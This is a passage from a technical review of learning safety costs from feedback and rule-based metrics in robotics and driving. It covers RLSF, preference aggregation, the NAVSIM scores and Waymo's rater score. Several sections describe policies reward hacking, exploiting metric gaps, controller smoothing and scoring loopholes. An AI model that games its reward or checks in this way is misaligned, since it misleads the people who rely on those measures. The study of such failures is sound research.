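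The test also cannot show human judgement doing better than the measurement. The Goal task contains vases and marked danger areas, and a person might reasonably consider a toppled vase worse than a wheel in a danger area. That opinion would count as an error, because the simulator's cost is taken as the correct answer. The test can therefore measure how much of a known cost the labels miss, but not whether they might capture harms that an incomplete cost leaves out.

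### Labels that make the cost too high

RLSF has the opposite problem. On Goal, it had far fewer collisions than the limit allowed but earned only a quarter of the baseline's return. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces the method for cases where the designer knows how much cost is acceptable but has no formula for the cost. An evaluator marks a stretch of a run unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The program then gives every step in the stretch the same label and trains a network on these labels to classify single steps.

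This copying makes the learned cost too high. Suppose the robot often crosses an empty patch of floor, and the patch occurs in 60 unsafe stretches and 40 safe ones. The network learns that a step on the patch is more likely to be unsafe than safe, so it assigns the step a cost of 1 even though nothing happens there. A collision never occurs in a safe stretch, so nothing in the labels leads the network to miss it. Chirra and colleagues prove that, if the labels cover every situation and the network fits them perfectly, a policy within the limit on the learned cost is also within the limit on the true cost. The overestimate is certain to disappear only if the evaluator labels every step separately.

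The original RLSF experiments on the Goal task did use a label for every step. With a limit of 40, RLSF reached an average return of 24.65 at a cost of 35.08, close to the 26.16 and 34.19 of the best run trained on the true cost. The collapse in the later study was therefore probably due more to the longer stretches its labels covered than to the method as a whole, although the limit was also stricter. The proof doesn't fully hold in practice, either. With a car-like robot on the same task, RLSF averaged a cost of 41.25, just over the limit, as did the best run trained on the true cost.

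For tasks where the robot should commit no violations, Chirra and colleagues mostly used one verdict per run. This was enough for Walker2d, where the robot broke the speed limit in 0.05 per cent of steps and earned 94 per cent of the return of the best true-cost run. A car that had to circle within boundaries earned only about two thirds of the return of its best true-cost run. Loosening the limit recovered some of the lost return, but the proof no longer applies if the designer loosens it by more than the overestimate, and nobody knows the size of the overestimate in advance.

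In the palm task, overestimating the learned cost is the less serious error because it is easier to notice. An overestimate makes the robot too cautious, so it leaves the screw in the person's hand and the engineer sees the problem at once. If the learned cost is too low, the robot completes its task and the error goes unnoticed until somebody measures the force.

A learned cost can also be reused on a different robot. Chirra and colleagues took a cost that RLSF had learned on Goal with a simple robot and used it to train a four-legged robot without any new labels. The four-legged robot had an average cost of 37.31 and a return of 1.20, compared with 40.86 and 1.45 when it trained on the true cost. For this to work, the researchers had to train the cost network without information about the robot's own body.

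### Judges who share a safety rule but want different things

Real labels usually come from several people. In the palm task, one person may prefer a quick pick-up and another a slow one, though neither wants a crushed finger. Lin and Brown proved that a network trained on everyone's labels together still learns the shared rule if the penalty for an unsafe step is large enough.

The proof relies on an earlier result about the Bradley–Terry model. Given unlimited data with mixed labels, the model ranks runs by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A run's Borda count here is the share of all runs it beats, averaged over the judges. If every judge prefers run A to run B, then A beats everything that B beats and also beats B itself, so A gets the higher score. The model's ranking therefore still follows the rule the judges share, however much they disagree about speed.

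In practice, a much smaller penalty can be enough. In one experiment, a ball had to roll at a chosen speed without crossing two lines, and each step was worth at most one point. For clips of 64 steps, the theorem requires a penalty of more than 128 points. The safety ranking still held when Lin and Brown used a penalty of 10, which they chose because larger penalties made it harder for the robot to explore.

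Where judges disagree, a large group can take over completely. Lin and Brown consider every pair of runs on which the groups disagree and count how many other runs the largest group ranks between the two. Let $N$ be the smallest such count and $T$ the total number of runs. If the group supplies more than this share of the labels, the learned ranking is identical to the group's own:

$$\frac{T-1}{N+T}$$

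With 100 runs and $N=50$, a takeover is certain once the group's share reaches 66 per cent. This threshold rises to 99 per cent if the group ranks some disputed pair next to each other, and it never falls below half. A smaller group may still distort the ranking.

This theorem can also work against safety, because it applies equally to disagreements about speed and about harm. If most judges would accept a hard press for a faster pick-up, the learned reward can fail to reflect the cautious minority's view at all, even though their labels are in the data.

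Lin and Brown instead avoid combining everyone's wishes into one reward. Their method infers which labels seem to reflect the same goal and learns a separate skill, meaning a small policy, for each goal. A second policy then chooses between these skills to do a new task, using a reward that ignores safety. If every skill avoids unsafe steps, so does any sequence of them. This guarantee doesn't hold when the limit is a budget of violations. Suppose the budget allows one violation, and one skill causes a violation at its first step while another causes one at its second step. Each skill alone stays within the budget, but a policy that switches between them can cause two violations.

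They tested this on six simulated tasks. In the table, a reward of 1 is what a policy trained with the true safety cost achieved, and a cost of 1 is that of a policy trained without any regard for safety:

| Training signal | Task reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and true safety cost | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from comparisons about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
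| Task reward plus a reward learned from mixed comparisons, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned from mixed comparisons (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

Comparisons about safety alone did as well as the true cost, which seems to contradict the overshoot on Goal and Button. The likely reason is that these six tasks allow no violations. Training a policy to avoid every violation doesn't require knowing how much worse one is than another, so a correct ranking can be enough, whereas a limit of 20 collisions does require that information. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. Small differences in the six-task table also mean little, because the true-cost policy used a different learning algorithm from the rest.

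The averages also obscure the skill method's weaker results in the task where the robot has to drive around six dangerous areas. Its two versions had safety costs of 0.069 and 0.166, compared with 0.038 for the true-cost policy, so the worse version committed about four times as many violations.

When one group supplied ten times as many labels as each of the others, the skill method's results changed little, but the approach that adds a learned reward to the task reward performed worse. Its average task reward over ten weights fell from 1.07 to 0.93, and its average safety cost rose from 0.35 to 0.45.

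When Lin and Brown also flipped some labels at random, the skill method became less safe while its task performance stayed almost the same. Using fewer labels had a similar effect. A designer who watches only the success rate could therefore miss the damage from poor labels. Programs also produced the labels in these experiments, and Lin and Brown leave open whether people's labels contain a shared safety rule that a network can find.

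### A test with human labels

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used human feedback in a simulated car race where the safety rule was to stay off the grass. A person compared 500 pairs of short clips, a reward model was trained on the answers, and the car used that model to plan its route. Cars trained on ordinary comparisons did not spend clearly more or less time on the grass than cars trained on simple labels such as "good" or "unsafe".

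In another version, the person first said whether each clip was safe and stated a preference only if both were. The car then spent significantly less time on the grass and slowed down for bends, but it also covered less track. The extra questions raised the average time per pair only from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds.

The improvement came from how Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded the answers. If only one clip was safe, they gave it a preference probability of 1. If both were safe, they gave the better one a probability of 0.75. In the Bradley–Terry model, 0.75 corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, and training stops widening the gap there. No finite difference corresponds to a probability of 1, so training keeps widening the gap between the scores of safe and unsafe clips. But they always recorded two unsafe clips as a tie, even if one car touched the grass with a wheel and the other left the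 track entirely, so these labels contain no more information about how severe a violation was than the verdicts on Goal do.

The researchers also trained a car on the game's own reward, which gives 10 points for each new piece of track and subtracts 1 for each step on the grass. This car achieved the highest return but still drove on the grass, spending about 50,000 steps there during training. This is weak evidence against measurement because the one-point penalty is small and the researchers didn't train a car with a measured limit.

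They then corrupted some of the human answers. The version with safety questions still performed well when 60 per cent of the answers about two safe clips were wrong. It was much more sensitive to errors on pairs with at least one unsafe clip, keeping some of its advantage with up to 10 per cent of those answers wrong and breaking down beyond 15 per cent. Almost all of the labels came from one person, and each policy had only ten test drives, so the exact percentages may not apply to other tasks. Still, a team that can check only some of its labels should probably start with the pairs that include an unsafe clip.

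## What do physical metrics leave out, and what do policies do with the gaps?

The Safety Gymnasium experiments used the simulator's cost as the correct answer, so they couldn't show what that cost left out. Automated driving offers a better test because researchers use one rule-based score both to rank driving policies and to train them, and others have since measured how this training affected behaviour outside the score.

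The score belongs to NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. A policy receives camera images and plans the car's path for the next four seconds. A program then simulates the drive while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and it computes the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

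- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object, and 0 for other collisions it causes.
- **DAC** (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, relative to a reference planner that has full information about the scene.
- **TTC** (time to collision) is 1 if the car avoids near misses.
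- **C** (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within fixed bounds.

The score is a weighted average multiplied by NC and DAC. A car that covers 80 per cent of the reference distance smoothly and without a near miss scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same car brakes harshly enough to fail the comfort check, it scores 0.75. If it instead clips a parked car, NC halves the score to 0.46, and if it leaves the road, DAC reduces the score to 0. Oddly, the weights give the same score, 7/12, to a car that stands still when it could have moved and to one that covers the full distance smoothly but has a near miss.

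*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) lists a NAVSIM score of 94.8 out of 100 for the recorded human drivers, who lose nearly all of the missing points on progress. A policy can therefore beat them only by getting further in four seconds. In *Vault*, Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate whichever of its own plans had earned a perfect score. It scored 92.9 for progress and 99.0 for comfort, compared with 87.5 and 99.9 for the humans. Getting further isn't necessarily reckless, but a driver who slows down out of caution loses points unless the slower speed prevents a near miss or a crash.

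### Driving the wrong way at no cost

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines changes in driving that barely affect PDMS. It identifies three reasons these changes have so little effect: the score omits a behaviour, a threshold hides differences in it, or the simulated controller alters the plan before the program scores it.

The clearest omission is driving direction. NAVSIM computes whether the car is on the correct side of the road but gives the result a weight of zero. To test the effect, the researchers shifted route-following paths sideways by up to 3.5 metres without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs in which both paths avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made almost equal progress and had identical results for near misses and comfort. The shifted cars drove an average of 8.80 metres against traffic, yet the average score differed by only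 about 0.00002. If direction had been a gate, the wrong-way paths would have scored about 0.80 lower.

These pairs show that a policy could drive the wrong way without losing points. Because the researchers constructed the paths by hand, they also had to look at policies trained on the score to see whether any learned to do this.

### Differences inside the passing range

PDMS scores comfort only as a pass or fail. Across 291,504 evaluations of different planners, the comfort check failed in only 0.14 per cent. On a set of difficult scenes, two versions of the DiffusionDrive planner and the human drivers reached, on average, only about a third of the permitted limit, even on the measure where they came closest to it. A ride like these could get much rougher before the score changed.

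A threshold also makes different paths tie. DiffusionDrive's second version proposes 800 paths per scene and selects one. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several paths with different amounts of zigzag shared the highest PDMS. An average tie included about 147 paths. Peak sideways acceleration among tied paths ranged from about 1 to 6 m/s², so selecting by PDMS alone does not favor the gentler ones.

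Training can make the ride rougher without clearly lowering the comfort pass rate. Reinforcement learning raised the overall score of Plan-R1, a policy for another driving benchmark, from 0.855 to 0.889 in traffic that did not react to the car. Its average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose by 18 per cent, from 0.765 to 0.901 m/s³, but its comfort pass rate did not change reliably. Both jerk values are low, so passengers might not mind the increase, but the pass rate would have been much the same if they did.

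Replacing the threshold with a graded comfort score is an obvious remedy. Zhu and colleagues tried three graded scores on DiffusionDrive's existing plans. DiffusionDrive's second version kept between 65 and 98 per cent of its lead over the first, so its higher PDMS didn't come mainly from the comfort threshold. All three scores still measured the car's motion after a simulated controller had smoothed it.

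### The controller between the plan and the score

NAVSIM scores the simulated car's movement, not the plan itself. A tracking controller steers a simplified model of a car along the planned path, but the model can't follow every jerk and wiggle. Large changes to a plan can therefore disappear before scoring. Smoothing the plans of DiffusionDrive's second version removed at least 70 per cent of the variation in heading but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01.

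This smoothing also hides how training changes the plans. ReCogDrive-2B first learned to imitate human drivers, then trained by reinforcement learning with PDMS as its reward. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the simulated car's peak acceleration along the direction of travel rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

One could object that passengers feel the car's movement and not the plan, so a controller that smooths a jagged plan is doing its job. Zhu and colleagues accept that this isn't a fault in itself. Their concern is that the gain may depend on one particular controller. They tested this by letting policies replan every half second in 288 scenes, most of them difficult, once with the tracking controller and once with exact playback, which moves the car precisely as planned. Each cell gives the average PDMS before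 and after reinforcement learning:

| Policy | Tracking controller | Exact playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Training improved three of the four policies when they ran with the controller but made them worse without it. Under playback, Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before training and 111 after.

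This problem seems to arise when the policy replans. The roughness of a single plan doesn't explain it, because when the researchers made Qwen-Drive's car follow its first plan for the full four seconds, switching to playback changed the trained policy's score by only 0.005. In an earlier playback test, 83 per cent of the trained policy's plans included slowing down, but the next plan usually set a higher speed than the previous one had set for the same moment. In one scene, the car accelerated from 5 to 17 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

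The reversal shows that a gain in PDMS depends on both the policy and the controller, so anyone who changes the controller needs to test the pair again. It doesn't show that these policies would crash on a road, because exact playback is also unrealistic, since no real car follows a jagged plan perfectly.

### What training did to the unscored behaviour

Zhu and colleagues also compared policies before and after training on a larger set of about 12,000 ordinary scenes. Lane keeping fails if the car strays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for about two seconds, not counting intersections. Heading variation adds up how sharply the planned path zigzags:

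| Policy | PDMS | Lane keeping | Correct direction | Heading variation (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

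After the training, ReCogDrive-2B's score rose by 0.042, but its failure rate on the lane-keeping test also rose, from 14 to 20 per cent of scenes. The score doesn't cover lane keeping, so this is the pattern one would expect from reward hacking. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on how much the designer cares about lane keeping compared with avoiding collisions and road departures.

NoRD trained on the same reward and improved on every measure in the table. So although an unscored behaviour can get worse without lowering the reward, it doesn't have to. NoRD also started from a much lower level, so it had more to gain from driving better in general. After training, it scored slightly below ReCogDrive-2B on driving direction (0.963 against 0.967) and only slightly above it on lane keeping.

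Another possible reason is that NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, so it can't produce an arbitrarily jagged plan. This would also explain why its gain persisted under exact playback. The researchers mention this explanation but did not test it. Testing it would require training the same policy with and without the restriction.

NoRD's results also show how a gate can make a single component's score misleading. After training, the car's plans were slower and shorter, but its reported progress rose by 0.091. PDMS counts progress as zero when a car crashes or leaves the road, and NoRD passed these gates in 92 per cent of scenes after training, up from 82. Among the runs that passed, average progress hardly changed.

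### The same gaps in robot arms

Physical metrics for manipulation usually leave out everything that happens before the end. Many simulated tasks count as complete once the object is in the right place. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle is resting on the can. If the robot takes the can without first moving the bottle, the bottle falls, but the run still counts as a success.

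Luo and colleagues built 97 simulated tasks, each with a safe solution and a more direct unsafe one, and tested four existing policies on them. The robots completed the task in 34 per cent of runs but did so safely in only 10 per cent, so about 71 per cent of the successes were unsafe. The researchers designed every task to include an unsafe shortcut, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary tasks. It also doesn't show reward hacking, because none of the policies had trained on these tasks.

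Some final-state checks run before the scene has settled. If a robot drops an orange onto a plate from too high, the check may register success just before the orange rolls off. To catch such cases, the researchers kept the simulation running for five seconds after each success. In tasks designed around this kind of hazard, about 84 per cent of successful runs were unsafe.

As in driving, better performance and safety sometimes go together. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often policies broke safety rules when they had the opportunity. On LIBERO, the policies that succeeded more often broke rules less often. On RoboCasa365, a set of more complex kitchen tasks, the more successful policies broke rules more often, but with only five policies this could be chance. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity,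 compared with 0.06 across all runs. Some of these robots apparently reached the goal through an unsafe contact.

A force limit, like the comfort check, creates a passing range. With a limit of 50 newtons in the palm task, the gripper could tap the hand twenty times at 49 newtons and pass. There seems to be no published case of a robot learning to do this, but some published limits are even more permissive. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) ends a trial only if the force exceeds 30 newtons in three consecutive readings, because one high reading could be sensor noise. That limit is meant to protect objects and the robot. If applied to people, it could miss a hard blow, because an impact on a free hand can end before the sensor takes a second reading.

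Limiting impulse instead of peak force accounts for how long contact lasts, but it can rate long, harmless contact as worse than repeated forceful taps. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) limits impulse for a robot that has to push past objects on a crowded shelf. If the palm task used one limit on total impulse, twenty 9-millisecond taps at 49 newtons would add up to about 9 newton-seconds, while resting harmlessly on the palm at 5 newtons for two seconds would add up to 10.

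The shelf study uses two limits because neither type of sensor is enough on its own. The wrist sensor measures the total force but can't separate several contacts at once. Touch sensors measure individual contacts but don't cover the whole arm.

A robot may also use whatever margin a limit allows. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026), a policy that pushes one part into another receives the force limit as an input. As the researchers relaxed the limit, the robot finished sooner and its peak force rose. This is the intended behaviour, but a limit set as a precaution may end up close to the force the robot normally uses.

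The execution gap appears when a program scores a simulated arm that moves differently from the real one. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy proposes up to 75 short action sequences, a simulator predicts the reward for each, and the robot carries out the one with the highest prediction. The researchers deliberately made the predictions wrong, for example by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. In another version, they added random errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. If each of 75 candidates gets its own error, the largest error along one axis will typically be around 24 centimetres. Choosing the highest prediction therefore tends to favour candidates whose errors raise their predicted reward, even though the policy hasn't changed.

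There is still little direct evidence that robots learn to exploit final-state checks. Wan and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to early July 2026, report that researchers had shown this behavior in language models solving reasoning problems but not yet in robot policies.

### Rewards written by a language model

Designers can also have a language model write the reward, which makes it easy to produce a rule that nobody has checked for omissions. The best-known system is Eureka. According to Wan and colleagues, it works in a loop:

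1. A language model reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes several reward functions in Python.
2. The system trains a policy with each one.
3. It ranks the reward functions by how well their policies do on the simulator's own measure of the task.
4. The language model modifies the best one, and the loop starts again.

The resulting rewards outperformed human-written ones on most tasks in a large benchmark. The ranking step weeds out rewards that sound sensible but train useless policies, although it checks only what the task measure includes.

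For the palm task, suppose one candidate reward penalizes force and produces a robot that takes the screw in 87 per cent of runs. Another has no force penalty, and its robot succeeds in 92 per cent. If the task measure is success, the loop keeps the second reward and can therefore discard a safety term that the language model had correctly included. Adding force to the ranking measure would prevent this, but a person would still have to choose the force limit.

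A successor, DrEureka, includes safety instructions in the language model's prompt to help the learned behaviour transfer to real robots. These instructions make a force term in the reward more likely but don't guarantee a suitable force limit. There is little published evidence on how often such rewards lead to unsafe contact.

Language models can also write checks that run while the robot works. Wan and colleagues note that one such system, Code-as-Monitor, tests whether the generated code runs but not whether it checks what the task requires. A program that stops the arm at 500 newtons instead of 50 would pass that test.

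### How far does adding a term go?

Defenders of written rules can reply that a known gap is easy to close. If PDMS ignores direction, the designers can add direction, whereas it is much harder to find and correct a mistake inside a reward model. NAVSIM's second version did this with an extended score, EPDMS, which has the same form:

$$\text{EPDMS}=\prod_{g\,\in\,\text{gates}} g\;\times\;\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

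The gates $g$ now include driving direction, and the components $c_k$, with weights $w_k$, include lane keeping and broader comfort checks. One comfort check, history comfort, also covers the car's movement just before the plan begins. Another, extended comfort, compares successive plans and fails if their motions differ too much.

Rescoring the old plans with EPDMS reduces the apparent gains but doesn't always remove them. ReCogDrive-2B's gain falls from 0.042 to 0.019, so the trained version still scores higher despite its worse lane keeping. Adding a term only penalises the behaviour, and improvements on other terms can outweigh the penalty. For DiffusionDrive's second version, the gain falls from 0.029 to 0.003, which could be chance.

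The full EPDMS test is harder because the policies also have to plan from artificially shifted starting positions. Both ReCogDrive versions and Qwen-Drive lost their gains on this test, with changes between −0.008 and +0.003, while NoRD still gained 0.079. On the test's original scenes, ReCogDrive-2B's extended comfort score fell from 0.764 to 0.329 after training, which PDMS could not have shown. The new terms don't account for the whole difference from the PDMS results, since the full test also uses computer-generated images.

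All of these policies had trained on the old score or a similar one, so the results don't show what happens when a policy optimises the new one. TOAD, a method that searches for a high-scoring path while the car drives, gives some indication. When it targeted PDMS, the direction score of the path with the highest predicted score fell from 0.94 to 0.91 within one round of search. When its target included direction, the paths it chose improved slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944 on original scenes and from 0.9369 to 0.9388 on altered ones. The two versions of TOAD also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that adding a term can protect the behaviour it measures.

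EPDMS does less to close the other gaps. In 269 of the 450 difficult scenes, some of DiffusionDrive's 800 candidate paths tied for the top EPDMS score, almost as many scenes as the 274 under PDMS. The program still scores the car's movement after the controller has smoothed the plan. Human judges also disagree with some EPDMS results.

A more complicated rule also has more places for mistakes. Xing and colleagues report that their policy scored 88.3 with the original EPDMS program and 91.2 with a corrected one, although the driving was no better. That difference is larger than the gains reported for many new driving policies.

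For robot arms, some researchers try to measure harm more generally instead of adding one limit at a time. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a penalty that grows gradually with the size of an impact. Ideally, the penalty would follow the probability of damage, but the researchers didn't have enough data on real damage and chose a curve themselves. *OopsieVerse* (2026) converts contact forces, temperature changes and contact with liquids into a common damage signal for simulated household tasks. This signal could cover a dropped bottle, a hot pan and a wet appliance without a separate rule for each task. Someone still has to decide how much force breaks a glass, and measuring damage to objects gives little information about what hurts a person.

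## What do human judges notice, and what do they miss?

Under EPDMS, the extended driving score, a driver can lose points for lane keeping by swinging out of the lane to pass a stopped van, or for progress by slowing down because a pedestrian looks undecided. Most people would call both good driving. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human drivers in NAVSIM's test recordings average only 0.87 for both lane keeping and progress, although they score at least 0.97 on collisions, road boundaries, direction, traffic lights and near misses.

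The researchers built 5,730 pairs of paths from such scenes, each with the human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed list. In the lane-against-progress pairs, one path leaves its lane and gets clearly further than the other, which stays in lane. In the progress-only pairs, both paths have perfect marks for everything except progress, and the human driver's path is the slower one. One of the authors then labelled the 1,166 test pairs:

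| Type of pair | Test pairs | Human driver's path preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping against progress | 663 | 608 (92%) |
| Progress only | 503 | 304 (60%) |

EPDMS agreed with 41.4 per cent of these labels, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers picked scenes where the score looked doubtful, so this figure doesn't measure its accuracy in ordinary driving. In the progress-only pairs, EPDMS always scores the faster path higher, so it agrees with the judge only when the judge rejects the human driver's path.

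When the paths' other scores were equal, the judge preferred the slower path in 60 per cent of pairs and the faster one in 40 per cent, so lowering the weight on progress wouldn't fix EPDMS. Whether a slow approach is sensible or timid depends on what else is in the scene, which the judge could take into account.

It is unknown how widely other people share these preferences. Song and colleagues had only one person label the test set, discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge, and did not measure agreement with a second judge. These choices may make the preferences look clearer than they are.

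They also trained a vision-language model to make the same choices, and it agreed with 76.0 per cent of the labels. Always choosing the human driver's path would have agreed with 78 per cent, which shows how much the labels depend on a preference for what the driver did. The model couldn't use that rule because its input didn't identify the human's path. Swapping the order of the two paths also changed 18 per cent of the model's answers.

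Written instructions can convey some of this sense of context. GPT-5 matched 82 per cent of the progress-only labels when given instructions based on the author's labelling guideline. With a more general prompt, it matched 55 per cent of the labels on the whole test set. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, so the instructions may explain only part of the gap.

### Grading a path by its resemblance to a rated one

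The robotaxi company Waymo turns human judgement into a score that a program can compute for any new path. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin et al., 2025) describes the dataset behind this score, which contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations such as animals or furniture on the road. For the scenes used in testing, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and grade each from 0 to 10. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters can deduct more if several faults coincide.

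The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a new path with the three rated ones. It checks where the car would be after three seconds and after five, and gives each comparison a score of

$$s\times 0.1^{\max(m-1,\;0)},\qquad m=\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\;\frac{\Delta_{\text{across}}}{\tau_{\text{across}}}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the rater's grade, $\Delta$ is the distance from the rated path in each direction, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. If the rated path starts at 11 m/s or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along the path and 1 metre across it after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. At each time, the program takes the highest score from the three comparisons. It then averages the scores for the two times and never returns less than 4.

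Suppose that after three seconds a car is 1.2 metres to the side of a path graded 10, and after five seconds it is within the tolerance. It scores 6.3 at the first check and 10 at the second, so its RFS is about 8.2.

People judged only three paths per scene, and a geometric rule scores all the others, so the rule's tolerances and minimum score both matter for safety. If the best-rated path stops before a crossing, a car that stops 4 metres further on can still get full marks. A path that heads for a pedestrian and a harmless path unlike any the raters graded can both get the minimum score of 4.

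The usual alternative is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures across 19 submitted planners: those that stayed closer to the recording tended to have a somewhat higher RFS. These results come from a larger comparison by Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *NTR*:

| Planner | RFS (higher is better) | ADE over five seconds (lower is better) |
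|---|---|---|
| NTR, two models combined | 8.05 | 2.64 m |
| Poutine | 7.99 | 2.74 m |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 3.57 m |
| AutoVLA | 7.56 | 2.96 m |

The top two do well on both measures, but FROST-Drive departs further from the recordings than AutoVLA and still has a higher RFS. One would expect this if a situation has several acceptable responses and the recording shows only one. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drives have an average RFS of 8.13 on the validation scenes. A perfect copy of them would therefore score well below 10.

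### Training on the raters' score

Rowe and colleagues raised Poutine's score on the official test from 7.91 to 7.99 by using RFS as the reward for reinforcement learning on 479 rated scenes. Xu and colleagues report that AutoVLA gained less from training with ADE as its reward, which they attribute mainly to the choice of reward. The two planners also learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

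In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain, from about 7.7 to 8.2 on 100 scenes held out of training. They picked the best version of the policy by its score on those same scenes, which probably inflates the result a little.

They also found two loopholes in RFS. It checks the car's position only twice, so the path can wander in between. It also counts only the best match, so a policy can learn to aim for whichever highly graded path is easiest to match. For training, they therefore checked the position every second and combined all three comparisons, giving more weight to higher grades.

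Combining the comparisons raised the best score on the held-out scenes from 7.99 to 8.15. The extra checks alone left it almost unchanged, at 7.97. But the final test used the ordinary RFS, which ignores the car's position between its two checks, so it couldn't have shown whether the extra checks prevented swerving.

In one variant, all the practice paths for a scene followed a single predicted manoeuvre, such as a left turn. The score on training scenes kept rising, reaching 8.16, while the score on held-out scenes fell from its peak of 7.86. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking. With only 338 training scenes, the policy may simply have memorised where the well-rated paths were.

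### A different question gets a different answer

People may still find danger in a path with a high RFS. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked people a narrower question about 151 scenes from Waymo's dataset: does the planned path add a threat that the recorded driver's path doesn't have? After further review by AI agents and people, the answer was yes for 65 per cent of the paths from the researchers' reimplementation of Poutine, which performed like the version before reinforcement learning. When the researchers sorted paths into ten bands by RFS, 40 per cent of those in the highest band still added a threat.

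Some of these failures came from the raters. In one scene, the recorded driver yielded to a cyclist, but the raters gave a 10 to a path that did not yield. The planner's path also failed to yield and received a 10. In another scene, the geometric comparison caused the failure. A path heading for the edge of the road received a 10 because it was close enough to a well-executed left turn.

The instructions asked people to flag any plausible added risk, including future risks, so the 65 per cent is not a crash rate. The largest category was poor driving quality, which affected 33 per cent of the paths. Threats of collision affected 17 per cent, which is still a lot for a planner whose RFS is close to that of the recorded drives.

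### How far do judges agree?

For the Poutine paths, three of the project's researchers labelled the scenes independently, and their answers overlapped by 79 per cent. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.71. Two people from outside the project were less consistent and found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a line drawn on a photograph.

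Practice seems to explain much of the difference. Two of the three researchers were at first about as inconsistent as the outsiders, and they improved after the guidance included more examples. Sun and colleagues didn't give the outsiders the same training. But judges also learn from examples what the designers consider a threat, so higher agreement doesn't prove that they got better at spotting danger.

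The judges disagreed for several reasons. Some people drive more cautiously than others. Some mistook a two-way road for a one-way road and saw no problem in drifting to the left. Others overlooked a path that crossed a double yellow line or drifted towards traffic cones, although the software's magnifier would have shown it. In a timing test, half of the labels took less than about five seconds.

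The Bradley–Terry model treats occasional slips, shared misreadings of the road, and differences in what people want as random noise. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of the slips, but it doesn't help if most people misread the road in the same way. Where people want different things, the largest group can dominate the learned reward.

People's sense of safety can vary even more than their judgement of a specific threat. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) analyses five-point ratings of how safe 494 street photographs look. Two people rating the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average, and about three quarters of pairs differed by at least one point.

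This disagreement limits how well any model can predict the ratings. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's ratings and each photograph's score is the average of $n$ ratings, the highest correlation a model can reach with those scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

The study's estimates fit this formula with $\rho$ at about 0.13. The ceiling is 0.37 with one rating per photograph, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. People may disagree more or less about robot videos than about street photographs, but a team that collects one safety rating per video should check how much its raters disagree before attributing poor predictions to its reward model.

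### Feeling safe and being safe

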